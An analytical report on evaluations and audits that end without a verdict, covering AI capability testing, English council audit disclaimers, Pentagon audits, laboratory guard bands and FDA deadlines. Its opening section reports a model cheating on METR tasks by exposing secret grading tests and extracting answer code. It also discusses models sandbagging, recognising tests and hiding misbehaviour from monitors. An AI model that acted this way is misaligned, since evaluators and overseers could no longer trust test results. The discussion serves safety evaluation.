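To rule out a danger, an evaluator needs an upper limit on what a model can do. METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not set a meaningful limit. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work.

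Cheating made the estimate difficult, because it depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

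| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring what a model has shown it can do but may be too lenient for ruling out a danger. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so the cautious choice for an upper limit is to count the attempt as a success. The estimate is then higher than the tests can reliably measure. Leaving out the cheating attempts instead removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. The interval then extends to more than five years of full-time work, so under the interval rule the verdict would be undecided for almost any limit.

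METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That conclusion may well have been right, but a trend is weakest as evidence when the question is whether a new model has departed from it. METR had also used the trend to set an upper limit in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but in that case it planned to check whether the model's measured time horizon fitted.

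OpenAI also had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion that relied on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the assessment as formal oversight.

### When more tests will not settle the question

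GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have cheated more times if given more attempts at the same tasks. Whether more testing can settle a deferred verdict depends on how rare the danger is, how well the test separates dangerous models from safe ones, and whether the model behaves normally during the test.

Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's beliefs about whether a model causes harm at some feared rate or half as often. Suppose a regulator initially considers the two rates equally likely and thinks that releasing the more harmful model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Release becomes the better choice after 915 clean trials if the feared rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

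The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Such suites can provide good evidence about common harms but not about rare ones. Kaur had to assume the harm rates because developers publish few estimates. A developer can therefore use the calculation to work out how many trials a claim needs, but not whether a particular model is safe.

A better test can provide more evidence than a larger one. Suppose a campaign by skilled attackers would get harmful help from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then reduces the odds of danger by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts if the feared rate were 0.1%. But a high success rate for attacks does not alone make a test informative. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would be no evidence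 of whether a model was dangerous.

To use this method, a developer has to try the campaign on a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says developers often have such models but almost never publish how often the attack works on them. Developers might also count too many trials. If an attacker sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous answer, all 100 prompts make up one trial, and an independent repeat has to start from the beginning.

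A model that recognises tests remains a problem even with a larger test or a more skilled attacker. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability, for example to improve its chances of release. This is particularly harmful to a rule-out evaluation, where the developer relies on low scores. A high score would still show that the model had the skill, unless it had cheated.

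More runs still help if a model recognises only some of them as tests. A model that would otherwise cause harm in 1% of runs, but recognises nine in ten as tests and behaves well in those, causes harm in 0.1% of all runs. The tester then needs about 3,000 runs without harm instead of 299.

More runs do not help if the model recognises every run as a test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model would recognise every run and behave perfectly in all of them. An unsafe model then has at least a 20% chance of a clean record, however long the test, so a clean record can never reduce the odds of danger by more than a factor of five. If the developer began with a 20% probability that the model was unsafe, that probability cannot fall below about 4.8%. With the running example's costs, the model passes only if the probability is below 4%, so the verdict would stay undecided even after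 a million runs.

A more realistic test could settle the verdict. If the chance that an unsafe model would recognise every run fell from 20% to 10%, enough clean runs could reduce the probability of danger to about 2.4%. Anthropic has started to build test scenarios from real internal records to make its tests more realistic. However, nobody knows the true chance of recognition. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to its recognising the tests. Testers can set aside runs in which a model mentions being tested, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is far from enough, since a model may recognise a test without saying so.

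Anthropic therefore also plans to rely on evidence that does not come from tests, such as monitoring models in use. But the company acknowledges that models may understand the monitoring better than it thinks. It also cannot monitor outside users until they have access.

An improvement in a model's behaviour can be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell real improvement from concealment.

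### The case for a precautionary default

When tests cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, the developer has to release it, block it, or release it with safeguards. Suppose safeguards reduce the loss from releasing an unsafe model from 100 to 10, but add a loss of 1 from wrongly blocked requests and extra computing, whether or not the model is safe. As before, blocking a safe model means a loss of 10. Releasing with safeguards then has the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is between about 1% and 45%. If the safeguards only halve the harm, the range shrinks to between 2% and 15%.

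On this reasoning, the decision on Opus 4 seems sensible, because Anthropic had serious but inconclusive evidence of danger and later described the cost of ASL-3 to the company as reasonable. But this depends on the safeguards working, so developers need to test those too. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that the company had not noticed earlier. During such a gap, a release with safeguards may be about as risky as an ordinary release.

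Critics can object that a precautionary default lets a company release a model without ever settling whether it is dangerous, and later events support them. Once Opus 4 was on sale with safeguards, Anthropic had less reason to finish the assessment, and the question about biological weapons was still open when the company replaced the policy. Anthropic also admits that, because it was uncertain, it had only a weak case for asking other developers and governments to act. A definite finding of danger might have had more influence.

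Still, a rule that blocked every undecided model might have held Opus 4 back until it was obsolete, if a laboratory trial takes longer than the time between models. A default like Anthropic's is harder to defend when no adequate safeguards exist. Version 2.2 had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards, so if a verdict at that level had been undecided, the only ready interim default would have been to hold the model back. Anthropic later said that one company might be unable to put the strongest measures in place alone.

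The opposite objection is that the safeguards restrict people without proof that anyone needs protection. They hinder biologists when they block legitimate questions, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the restriction is justified because Anthropic withholds details of the attacks it has in mind. But requiring proof first would mean treating every undecided model as safe. For a danger this severe, that is reasonable only if the danger is very unlikely or the safeguards do little good. The objection is stronger against restrictions that never end. In 2025 Anthropic said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but its current plan is to maintain or strengthen them.

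A deadline would partly answer both objections. For example, a rule could require the developer to decide again before its next major release, and to publish how many legitimate requests the safeguards had blocked and what evidence it still lacked. Anthropic already says in its risk reports, due every three to six months, whether it thinks its models have crossed each threshold. But it can report the same uncertainty each time, and the policy does not say how long a model may remain on sale while that uncertainty lasts.

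## Financial audits that ended without an opinion

An evaluator can meet a deadline and still lack the evidence for a verdict. Since 2024, auditors in England have met new legal deadlines partly by issuing hundreds of reports that give no opinion on the accounts of councils and other local bodies. Such a report, called a disclaimer of opinion, closes the audit of one year's accounts without a verdict and leaves the next auditor with figures that nobody has confirmed.

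### The four audit opinions

An auditor tries to get enough evidence to be reasonably sure that a set of accounts contains no material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. An auditor who succeeds gives an unmodified, or "clean", opinion. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 705 (Revised June 2016)*, issued by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), covers the other three opinions. The choice among them depends on whether the problem is a misstatement or missing evidence, and whether its effects are pervasive.

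| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are misstated | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

Effects are pervasive if they extend beyond particular items, if they involve or could involve a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if they concern a note that readers need in order to understand the rest. Suppose a council owns property worth £400 million. If the auditor cannot check the value of one £10 million depot, a qualified opinion is probably enough. If the council has lost the records for all its property, the auditor has to disclaim an opinion.

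An adverse opinion is a fail, and a disclaimer is an undecided verdict. A qualified opinion can be a partial fail or a partly undecided verdict, and the wording shows which. In the first case the auditor approves the accounts "except for the effects" of a misstatement, and in the second "except for the possible effects" of missing evidence.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion must explain why the evidence was missing and describe any other problem that would have required a modified opinion. The report therefore discloses known faults even though the auditor reaches no verdict. But the auditor may not give a clean opinion on part of the accounts in the same report, because that would contradict the disclaimer.

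When managers withhold evidence, the auditor must ask them to provide it, raise the matter with the board and look for another way to get it. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must resign if the law allows it, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Like Case's rule for audits of record systems, the standard treats withheld evidence as missing, not as proof of a fault. Managers who expect an adverse opinion might therefore prefer to withhold evidence, unless lenders and regulators treat a disclaimer just as harshly.

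### The English backlog and the backstop dates

Nearly 500 local bodies in England, including councils, police forces and fire services, publish accounts that need an outside audit. Only 1% of them published audited accounts for 2022/23 by the original deadline, according to the government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England*. The backlog had grown to almost 1,000 audits, according to *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026) by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants. In *From reset to recovery* (2026), the accounting firm EY, which audits about a fifth of the sector, blames the backlog on increasingly complex accounts, weak council finance teams, fragmented leadership and a shortage of auditors.

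These late audits were deferrals, since the auditors still meant to finish them, but the deadlines no longer had much effect. In July 2024 the government announced six legal "backstop" dates. Local bodies had to publish audited accounts for every year up to 2022/23 by 13 December 2024, and a separate date applied to each of the next five years. A new code required auditors to give their opinions in time. Auditors who lacked evidence on the date had to report anyway, and the government predicted hundreds of disclaimers in its announcement (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2024).

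ISO's sampling plans also set a maximum length for a test, but an inspector who reaches it must accept or reject the batch. Auditors who reach a backstop date can end the audit without an opinion instead of guessing.

Some bodies are exempt from the backstop date, for example while an auditor considers a serious objection from a local elector. Any other body that misses the date must publish an explanation, and the government names the body on a public list. The list had 68 names after the first backstop, 50 after the second and 33 after the third. Lindsey Marsh Drainage Board was on all three lists. It had no appointed auditor each time, and a deadline has little effect when nobody is assigned to do the audit.

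### Publication and assurance by year

The table compares the government's publication figures with opinion counts from Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), the company that appoints auditors for most of these bodies. The counts exclude pension funds and are as of each backstop date.

| | Up to 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backstop date | 13 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 27 February 2026 |
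| Published on time | 84% | 87% | 91% |
| Disclaimed because of the backstop | Hundreds expected | 217 of 459 (47%) | 188 of 457 (41%) |
| Qualified because of the backstop | – | 8 (2%) | 43 (9%) |
| Unmodified | – | 179 (39%) | 183 (40%) |
| Not yet delivered | – | 48 (10%) | 36 (8%) |

Delay fell much faster than assurance rose. Nine in ten bodies now publish on time, but only four in ten have a clean opinion by the backstop date, a share that has hardly changed. Most of the improvement in assurance came from qualified opinions, in which the auditor could vouch for most of the accounts but not all. These rose from 8 to 43.

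The rise from 1% to 84% also exaggerates the gain in speed. The 1% refers to the original deadline for 2022/23, but the first backstop came more than 20 months after that financial year ended. The second and third backstops each came about 11 months after the year-end, so the rise from 87% to 91% is a fairer comparison.

McGovern (2026), the minister for local government, reported in *Outcomes of the 27 February 2026 local audit backstop* that about 45% of bodies had received disclaimers, while PSAA's figure is 41%. The difference seems to come from the denominator. The 190 disclaimers, including two issued for other reasons, are 45% of the 421 opinions that auditors had delivered, but less than 42% of all 457 bodies. McGovern also said that almost 3% of published opinions had gone from a disclaimer back to a clean opinion, and 9% from a disclaimer to a qualified one.

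Late opinions have since raised the totals. PSAA's *May 2026 update* (2026) reports that auditors had delivered 433 opinions for 2024/25 by 31 March 2026, of which 240 were disclaimed or qualified because of the backstop. Its *August 2026 update* (2026) gives a total of 440 by 31 July, without a breakdown by type.

Late opinions are mostly disclaimers. In the year after the 2023/24 backstop, auditors delivered 31 more opinions for 2023/24, of which 26 were disclaimers caused by the backstop, bringing the total of such disclaimers to 243. If the 36 late opinions for 2024/25 follow the same pattern, the total for that year will be about 218, and it would be 224 if all 36 were disclaimers. Some improvement therefore seems certain, although ICAEW expected the two years to end up relatively comparable.

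Clearing the disclaimers is still taking longer than the government hoped. In 2024 it wanted most bodies to stop receiving backstop disclaimers after the 2024/25 accounts. In December 2025, McGovern (2025) told Parliament that this would not happen and that many bodies would receive disclaimers for another two years. The government now aims to clear them all by the end of 2027–28. The deadlines are also getting shorter. The next backstop date, 31 January 2027, is ten months after the year-end, and the one after that is eight months after the year-end.

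### What the next auditor inherits

An auditor normally takes last year's audited closing balance as this year's starting point and checks only what has changed. Suppose a council reports that its reserves fell from £50 million to £47 million over the year, and the auditor checks every transaction and confirms the £3 million fall. If the opening figure was £20 million too high, the closing figure is too, and checking this year's transactions will not reveal the error.

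After a disclaimer, the auditor has to examine balances built up over several years. This work depends on old records and on staff who remember how the council prepared them, so it probably gets harder with time. An error could also matter a great deal to a council in difficulty. Councils separate reserves they can spend from those they cannot, and EY points out that putting an amount in the wrong group can make a council look more secure than it is.

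EY describes a typical recovery as a disclaimer in the first year, a qualified opinion in the second and a clean opinion in the third. Its own disclaimers fell from 87 for 2023/24 to 63 for 2024/25. Many of those 63 audits included substantial work. In audits that ended in a disclaimer or a qualified opinion, EY completed 78% of its planned procedures for police and fire bodies, for example, and 51% for unitary councils, which have more complicated accounts. The FRC's *Local Audit Backlog Disclaimed Opinions* confirms that an auditor who disclaims may still check individual balances to help the next audit.

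EY had too few staff to rebuild assurance everywhere at once, so it concentrated on the bodies most likely to recover. This should produce more clean opinions sooner, but the councils with the worst records wait longest. EY divided its councils into four groups by how well they had prepared for the audit. The least prepared group had about five times as many reported control weaknesses as the best prepared. Across all the groups, five councils had failed to compare their records with their bank statements.

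Auditors still reported these faults because they must examine how a body manages its money even when they disclaim an opinion on its accounts. EY issued all of its statutory recommendations, which are formal warnings, to the least prepared group. As auditors resolve the easier cases, a disclaimer will probably become stronger evidence of poor financial management, although its wording will stay much the same.

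Nobody knows the full cost of rebuilding assurance. According to PSAA's *If a body has received a modified audit opinion for a reason*, the government announced £49 million in April 2025 to clear the backlog and rebuild assurance. In July 2026, PSAA approved another £4.5 million for the methods, training and guidance that audit firms needed to issue so many disclaimers and prepare for recovery. PSAA's *Consultation outcome on Firms’ Project Cost Fee Variations* (2026) sets the charge to each affected body at 7% of its 2024/25 audit fee, which implies that their ordinary fees total about £64 million. The government has said it will reimburse them.

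PSAA will charge separately for work on individual bodies' accounts, which the £4.5 million does not cover. PSAA's *Summary of response to 2025/26 fee scale consultation* explains that nobody can reliably estimate these charges in advance. A decision to disclaim therefore committed the government to paying an unknown amount.

### The Whole of Government Accounts

The Treasury combines the accounts of more than 10,000 public bodies into the Whole of Government Accounts. In June 2026, the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government for Parliament, disclaimed an opinion on them for the third year running. It again cited the lack of assurance over English local government. Uncertainty about some of the bodies' accounts prevented a verdict on the combined accounts, as it would under most of the combining rules described earlier.

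Dunton (2026), in *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year*, gives the figures for English local authorities.

| Data submitted | 2023–24 accounts | 2024–25 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Audited | 16 | 21 |
| Unaudited | 224 | 280 |
| None | 167 | 107 |

The number of authorities that sent no data fell by 60, but almost all of that improvement was in unaudited data. The share of authorities without audited data fell only from 96% to 95%. The NAO describes the 280 submissions as "unaudited or disclaimed", so some may come from bodies whose audits had formally finished.

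The low number of audited submissions is surprising, because 183 local bodies had a clean opinion for 2024/25 by the end of February 2026. That count includes bodies other than councils, but much of the difference is probably due to timing. An opinion that arrives 11 months after the year-end meets the backstop deadline but may still be too late for the Treasury's timetable.

The Treasury estimates from each missing body's last submission that the missing data makes the government's net liabilities look £59.2 billion too high and its net spending £14.8 billion too low. These estimates become less precise each year that a body sends nothing, and 55 public bodies have sent no data in any year since 2020–21. The head of the NAO, Gareth Davies, still considers the accounts useful for managing public finances, although the disclaimer means that the NAO cannot confirm the figures.

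### The arguments over the reset

In *Addressing the local audit backlog* (2024), the government defended the reset by arguing that there was no viable alternative, that further delay would cost taxpayers more, and that auditors should concentrate on recent accounts, where their work is most valuable. The last argument is strong because an auditor of the 2024/25 accounts needs one reliable opening balance, not a separate opinion on each of the previous four or five years. Finishing every old audit would have used scarce staff on opinions with little remaining use. The drawback is that nobody may ever examine some of the transactions in those years.

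A Scottish case shows how delay can do harm. Clackmannanshire Council's audited accounts for 2023/24 appeared almost two years after the legal deadline, according to Audit Scotland's *Collective leadership needed to tackle significant audit delays at Clackmannanshire Council*. Meanwhile, the council set budgets and tax levels without up-to-date financial information. Its draft accounts were also late. English bodies have become quicker at publishing drafts, and 98% had done so for 2024/25 by early November 2025. Current unaudited figures are probably more useful to a council setting a budget than no figures.

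Auditors accept much of this but object to how the government measures success. EY says the reset deliberately trades assurance for speed, and wants national targets to track how many bodies move from disclaimed to qualified and then to clean opinions. If the target is publication by the backstop date, a disclaimer counts as much as a clean opinion. Similarly, a company that judged its release gates by how many verdicts they returned on time would count an undecided verdict as much as a decided one.

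Davies went further in February 2026, when the NAO's *Step change needed in government financial management* quoted him describing English local government as "a cautionary tale" in which taxpayers do not get "the most basic form of financial accountability". As head of the NAO, he had a direct interest, since these gaps had prevented the office from giving its own opinion. He has still welcomed the measures to restore normal audits.

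People also disagree about who caused the missing evidence. The government says the disclaimers were largely outside local bodies' control and that nobody should judge the bodies unfairly for them. It expected lenders and credit rating agencies to consider each case separately. Many bodies told PSAA that they had prepared their accounts on time and that the auditors had lacked capacity. But EY says timely audits depend mainly on whether the body can support them. Almost 90% of the bodies it audits met the deadline for draft accounts, but it rated only five as fully ready for audit. Local bodies and auditors each have reasons to blame the other, because blame may affect who pays.

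PSAA attributes 188 of the 190 disclaimers for 2024/25 to the backstop, but a council can also miss that deadline because its records are poor. The FRC allows an auditor to attribute a disclaimer to management instead if the body significantly delayed its accounts or withheld evidence. Two of the councils EY audited had not given it the evidence it needed by the backstop date. A lender would have to read the auditor's reasons to distinguish such a council from one whose auditor started late.

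### The US Department of Defense

English disclaimers resulted mostly from a deadline. The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, has received a disclaimer every year since its first full audit in 2018. The department could not provide enough reliable evidence to show that its 2025 accounts were fair, according to its inspector general (DoW OIG, 2026). It received its ninth consecutive disclaimer, for fiscal year 2026, on 16 November 2026.

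More time alone would not have solved this problem. The department uses about 149 financial management systems, some with 50-year-old code, according to *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The term "disclaimer" therefore covers both a council whose auditor ran out of time and a department that could not produce the records.

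A repeated disclaimer can still lead to improvements, because the auditors list what is wrong. *DOD Financial Management* (Khan, 2026), testimony to Congress from its audit office, the GAO, reports that the first full audit of the Department of Defense produced 2,595 notices of findings and recommendations. The audits have since helped the department save money, improve its systems and keep better track of its inventory. In 2025, for example, the Army closed 23 of 24 findings about the future cost of cleaning up and disposing of its assets.

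The department's units also receive their own opinions, which show progress that the overall verdict does not reflect. Six of 24 units had clean opinions in 2018 and 11 of 28 in 2025. The Marine Corps has had one every year since 2023. For 2026, Reuters reported clean opinions for 14 of 25 units, covering 56% of the department's assets. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, which summarizes a Breaking Defense article, reports 12 clean opinions, with four more expected by February 2027, and says that coverage would reach 56% only then. The Reuters figure may therefore include opinions that auditors have not yet issued.

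However, the number of serious weaknesses auditors found across the department rose from 20 in 2018 to 26 in 2025. The latest change was a fall from 28 to 26, because one weakness was resolved and another was merged. Neither this count nor the number of clean opinions measures progress precisely, because auditors can find more weaknesses as they look harder and the department can reorganise its units. The department plans to reduce its 25 separate opinions to eight, after which the number of clean opinions will not be comparable with earlier years.

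The department has kept receiving money despite the disclaimers. It spends more than $1 trillion a year, and the president requested $1.5 trillion for 2027, an increase of 44%. Continuing to fund it in the meantime is understandable, since Congress could hardly close the armed forces until their accounts were in order. But this means the main direct harm of a disclaimer is to others, who have to rely on unconfirmed figures. For example, the GAO has been unable to give an opinion on the accounts of the whole federal government since 1997, and the department is one of three main reasons.

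Congress has required the department to get a clean opinion by the end of 2028, and the deadline has already changed how it prepares. It previously tried to correct weaknesses in its controls, the routine checks that keep records accurate. It now plans to use large manual samples and AI tools to gather evidence for its largest balances, and it will not prioritize important control weaknesses for at least two years. Khan welcomed the new effort but questioned whether the results would last. A clean opinion obtained this way would show that one year's figures were fair, but not that the department could produce fair figures the next year without the same effort.

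### The missing comparison groups

All English bodies except the exempt ones faced the same backstop dates, so there is no similar group to compare them with. The exempt bodies would make a poor comparison because the reasons for their exemption, such as legal disputes, also delay audits. New audit contracts started with the 2023/24 accounts, in the middle of the recovery, and the government has also raised the size limits that determine which bodies need a full audit. Some of the improvement in publication might have occurred anyway, though the rise from 1% to 84% at the first backstop is hard to explain without the backstop.

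Other parts of the UK offer only weak comparisons. *Local Government Auditor's Report 2026* (O'Neill, 2026) records that all 11 councils in Northern Ireland received unqualified opinions for 2024–25. This suggests that widespread disclaimers are not inevitable in UK local government, but a system with 11 councils may be easier to run. Similarly, nobody can say how much the Defense Department would have improved without annual audits, because no comparable department went without them.

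The records also cannot show how many disclaimed accounts were wrong, because the auditors issued disclaimers when they could not tell. Evidence about the audits themselves is limited too. In its early 2024 consultation, DLUHC, then the ministry for local government, reported that regulators would stop routine quality inspections of audits for years up to 2022/23. Auditors could estimate how many disclaimed accounts were wrong by fully auditing a random sample of them. The estimate would help lenders decide how much a disclaimer should worry them and help the government judge what it gave up to clear the backlog.

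## Certification and approval under deadlines

English auditors who reach a legal deadline without enough evidence can disclaim an opinion. Authorities that approve drugs or AI tests also have deadlines, and the law determines what happens if they miss them. Measurement laboratories have a simpler problem because they can calculate how uncertain a result is.

### Guard bands and the conditional pass

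ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that certifies whether an item meets a specification to agree on a decision rule with the customer before the work starts, unless the specification already contains one. This rule states how the verdict takes account of measurement uncertainty. ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, explains the main options in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019).

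Suppose an instrument's error must not exceed 10.0 units, and a laboratory measures it as 9.8 with an uncertainty of 0.3. The true error is probably between 9.5 and 10.1. This range includes the limit, so the result would be inconclusive under the interval rule.

A guard band is a margin between the official limit and the highest reading the laboratory will accept. Laboratories often set it equal to the uncertainty, which here lowers the highest acceptable reading to 9.7. The table shows the verdict on a reading of 9.8 under each rule.

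| Decision rule | Highest reading that passes | Verdict on 9.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No guard band | 10.0 | Pass |
| Guard band of 0.3, two verdicts | 9.7 | Fail |
| Guard band of 0.3, four verdicts | 9.7 | Conditional pass |
| Average risk of a false pass at most 2% | 9.996 | Pass |

With four verdicts, a reading from 9.7 to 10.0 is a conditional pass, one from 10.0 to 10.3 is a conditional fail, and anything higher is a fail. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution and the laboratory knows nothing else about the instrument, the chance that the true error is over the limit is about 2% at a reading of 9.7, 9% at 9.8 and 50% at 10.0.

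The rule in the last row controls the average risk across all the customer's instruments. It suits a customer whose records show that most of the instruments are well within the limit. An individual instrument that passes can still have a much higher risk, which ILAC warns can be close to 50%.

A team could also derive the guard band from its costs. With the costs from the earlier example, Chow's rule passes readings below about 9.74 and fails those above about 10.04. The undecided zone is mostly below the limit because a false pass costs more than a false fail. The four-verdict rule instead has equal zones on both sides of the limit.

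A guard band can also protect the person under investigation. In ILAC's example of speeding fines, the police must be 99.9% certain that a driver exceeded the limit. With the limit and uncertainty used here, they would need a reading of nearly 10.5. Anti-doping laboratories likewise add a margin to their limits before reporting a violation.

None of this determines what happens after a conditional pass. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* states that it gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result. A more precise measurement might resolve it. If a second laboratory also read 9.8 but had an uncertainty of only 0.1, the instrument would pass outright. But somebody has to order and pay for that measurement, and a customer who sees the word "pass" may not do so.

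The name of the verdict may therefore matter. According to the instrument maker Fluke, the standard ISO 14253-1 calls a reading in this zone "indeterminate", while some organisations prefer "conditional". Rohde & Schwarz's *Decision Rule for making Statements of Conformity* (2021) uses the four verdicts and marks conditional passes and conditional fails with separate codes in its data reports. A customer could program its software to hold back instruments with those codes.

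### Review deadlines and drug safety

A drug regulator may need months to decide whether its doubts about a drug matter. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States, had no time limit for its reviews until 1992. Congress then allowed it to charge companies fees, and in return the agency accepted target dates for 90% of its reviews. The target was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others, and the 12-month target was reduced to 10 months after 1997.

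KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines. The agency still had a strong reason to comply, since missing them could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. KFF Health News also reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

If the FDA misses its target date for a decision, the drug stays off the market. The FDA can also meet the date without approving the drug, by sending the company a "complete response letter" that explains what is wrong with the application. The company can then resubmit, so the letter often works as a deferral. The FDA can extend the target date by three months if the company submits important new data.

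Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials questioned how robust the finding was. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis over a longer period.

The first analysis looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. After the deadlines began, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, the chance of approval had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. For other drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did, which is good evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

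Carpenter and colleagues then took 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 and compared those approved in the two months before the deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience.

| Later event | Odds ratio for approval just before the deadline |
|---|---|
| New boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US label | 3.27 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 |
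| Some dosage forms discontinued | 1.54 (not significant) |

An odds ratio of 3.27 means roughly 3.27 times the risk only when the event is rare. If 5% of other drugs later received a boxed warning, about 15% of those approved in the two months before the deadline would. Drugs approved in those two months also had significantly more safety alerts.

The paper suggests that a deadline mainly reduces the time for the last stage of a review, when the agency settles the label warnings and risk-management plans. Reviewers also face unequal penalties, because a missed deadline is obvious at once, while a poor decision may not come to light for years, if ever.

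Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say the data contained several clear errors and the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected the data and added other variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli and Lanthier had also challenged the 2008 study, and the FDA has an interest in defending its reviews, but neither fact makes the data errors less important.

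Another group, Downing and colleagues (2017), did find a link, though a weaker one. They followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, according to their abstract in katheride's library post *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. Those approved near the deadline had 1.90 times the rate of later safety events, with a 95% interval from 1.19 to 3.05. The earlier study probably included some of the same drugs, so the two results are not fully independent. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals. If withdrawals were as rare in the 2012 study, its odds ratio of 6.92 depends on very few drugs.

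These studies can't easily separate the effects of hurried review from those of difficult cases. If the FDA approves straightforward drugs early, those left near the deadline will be riskier on average even if nobody hurries. Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events, which is consistent with this explanation. Comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved just after could test it. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the later group should have at least as high a rate of safety events.

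Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoid part of this problem by studying dates unrelated to any individual application. In their data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, compared with 8.3% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. They know of no country that formally judges its regulator on calendar-year output. They suggest that officials simply want to finish pending work before the year ends, and December approvals were especially numerous when the year had started slowly.

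Drugs approved in December, at the end of a month or before a national holiday had more reported adverse effects, including deaths. These drugs did not seem more complex than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision. Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure because a widely used drug will have more of them, but the study includes checks for this.

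Cohen and colleagues estimate that hurried reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They call this a rough calculation, and it leaves out the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are usually too cautious, a hurried approval could do more good than harm. All these studies cover only approved drugs, so they can't show whether deadlines lead regulators to hastily reject good ones.

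One remedy they propose is a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during busy periods would get another review before the final go-ahead. In effect, the agency would change a doubtful pass into a deferral. Another remedy is to spread approvals more evenly over the year.

A longer deadline may also help. The FDA later added two months to its reviews, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The share of applications approved in the first round then rose from 54.8% to 71.9%, and many more approvals came before the target date. Other changes at the same time may explain part of the rise. If the extra two months caused the whole rise, and each additional approval avoided a second round lasting a year, the average saving across all applications would be about two months, roughly offsetting the added time.

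### Approval with evidence still owed

Regulators can also approve a drug and require the company to supply the missing evidence afterwards. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition with an unmet medical need based on a result that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For a cancer drug, that result might be tumour shrinkage. The company must then run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit.

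While that trial is under way, patients can get the drug even though its benefit is still undecided. Suppose a drug has a 70% chance of working and the trial takes three years. Early approval means an expected 0.9 years on the market for a drug that does not work, while waiting withholds a working drug for an expected 2.1 years. If a year of each does equal harm, early approval is better. But a company already selling its drug has less reason to finish the trial quickly. If the trial took seven years as a result, the expected time on sale for an ineffective drug would also reach 2.1 years, and early approval would no longer be better.

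*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports what happened to 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020.

| Outcome | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Converted to traditional approval | 33 (63%) |
| Withdrawn from the market | 11 (21%) |
| Still under accelerated approval | 8 (15%) |

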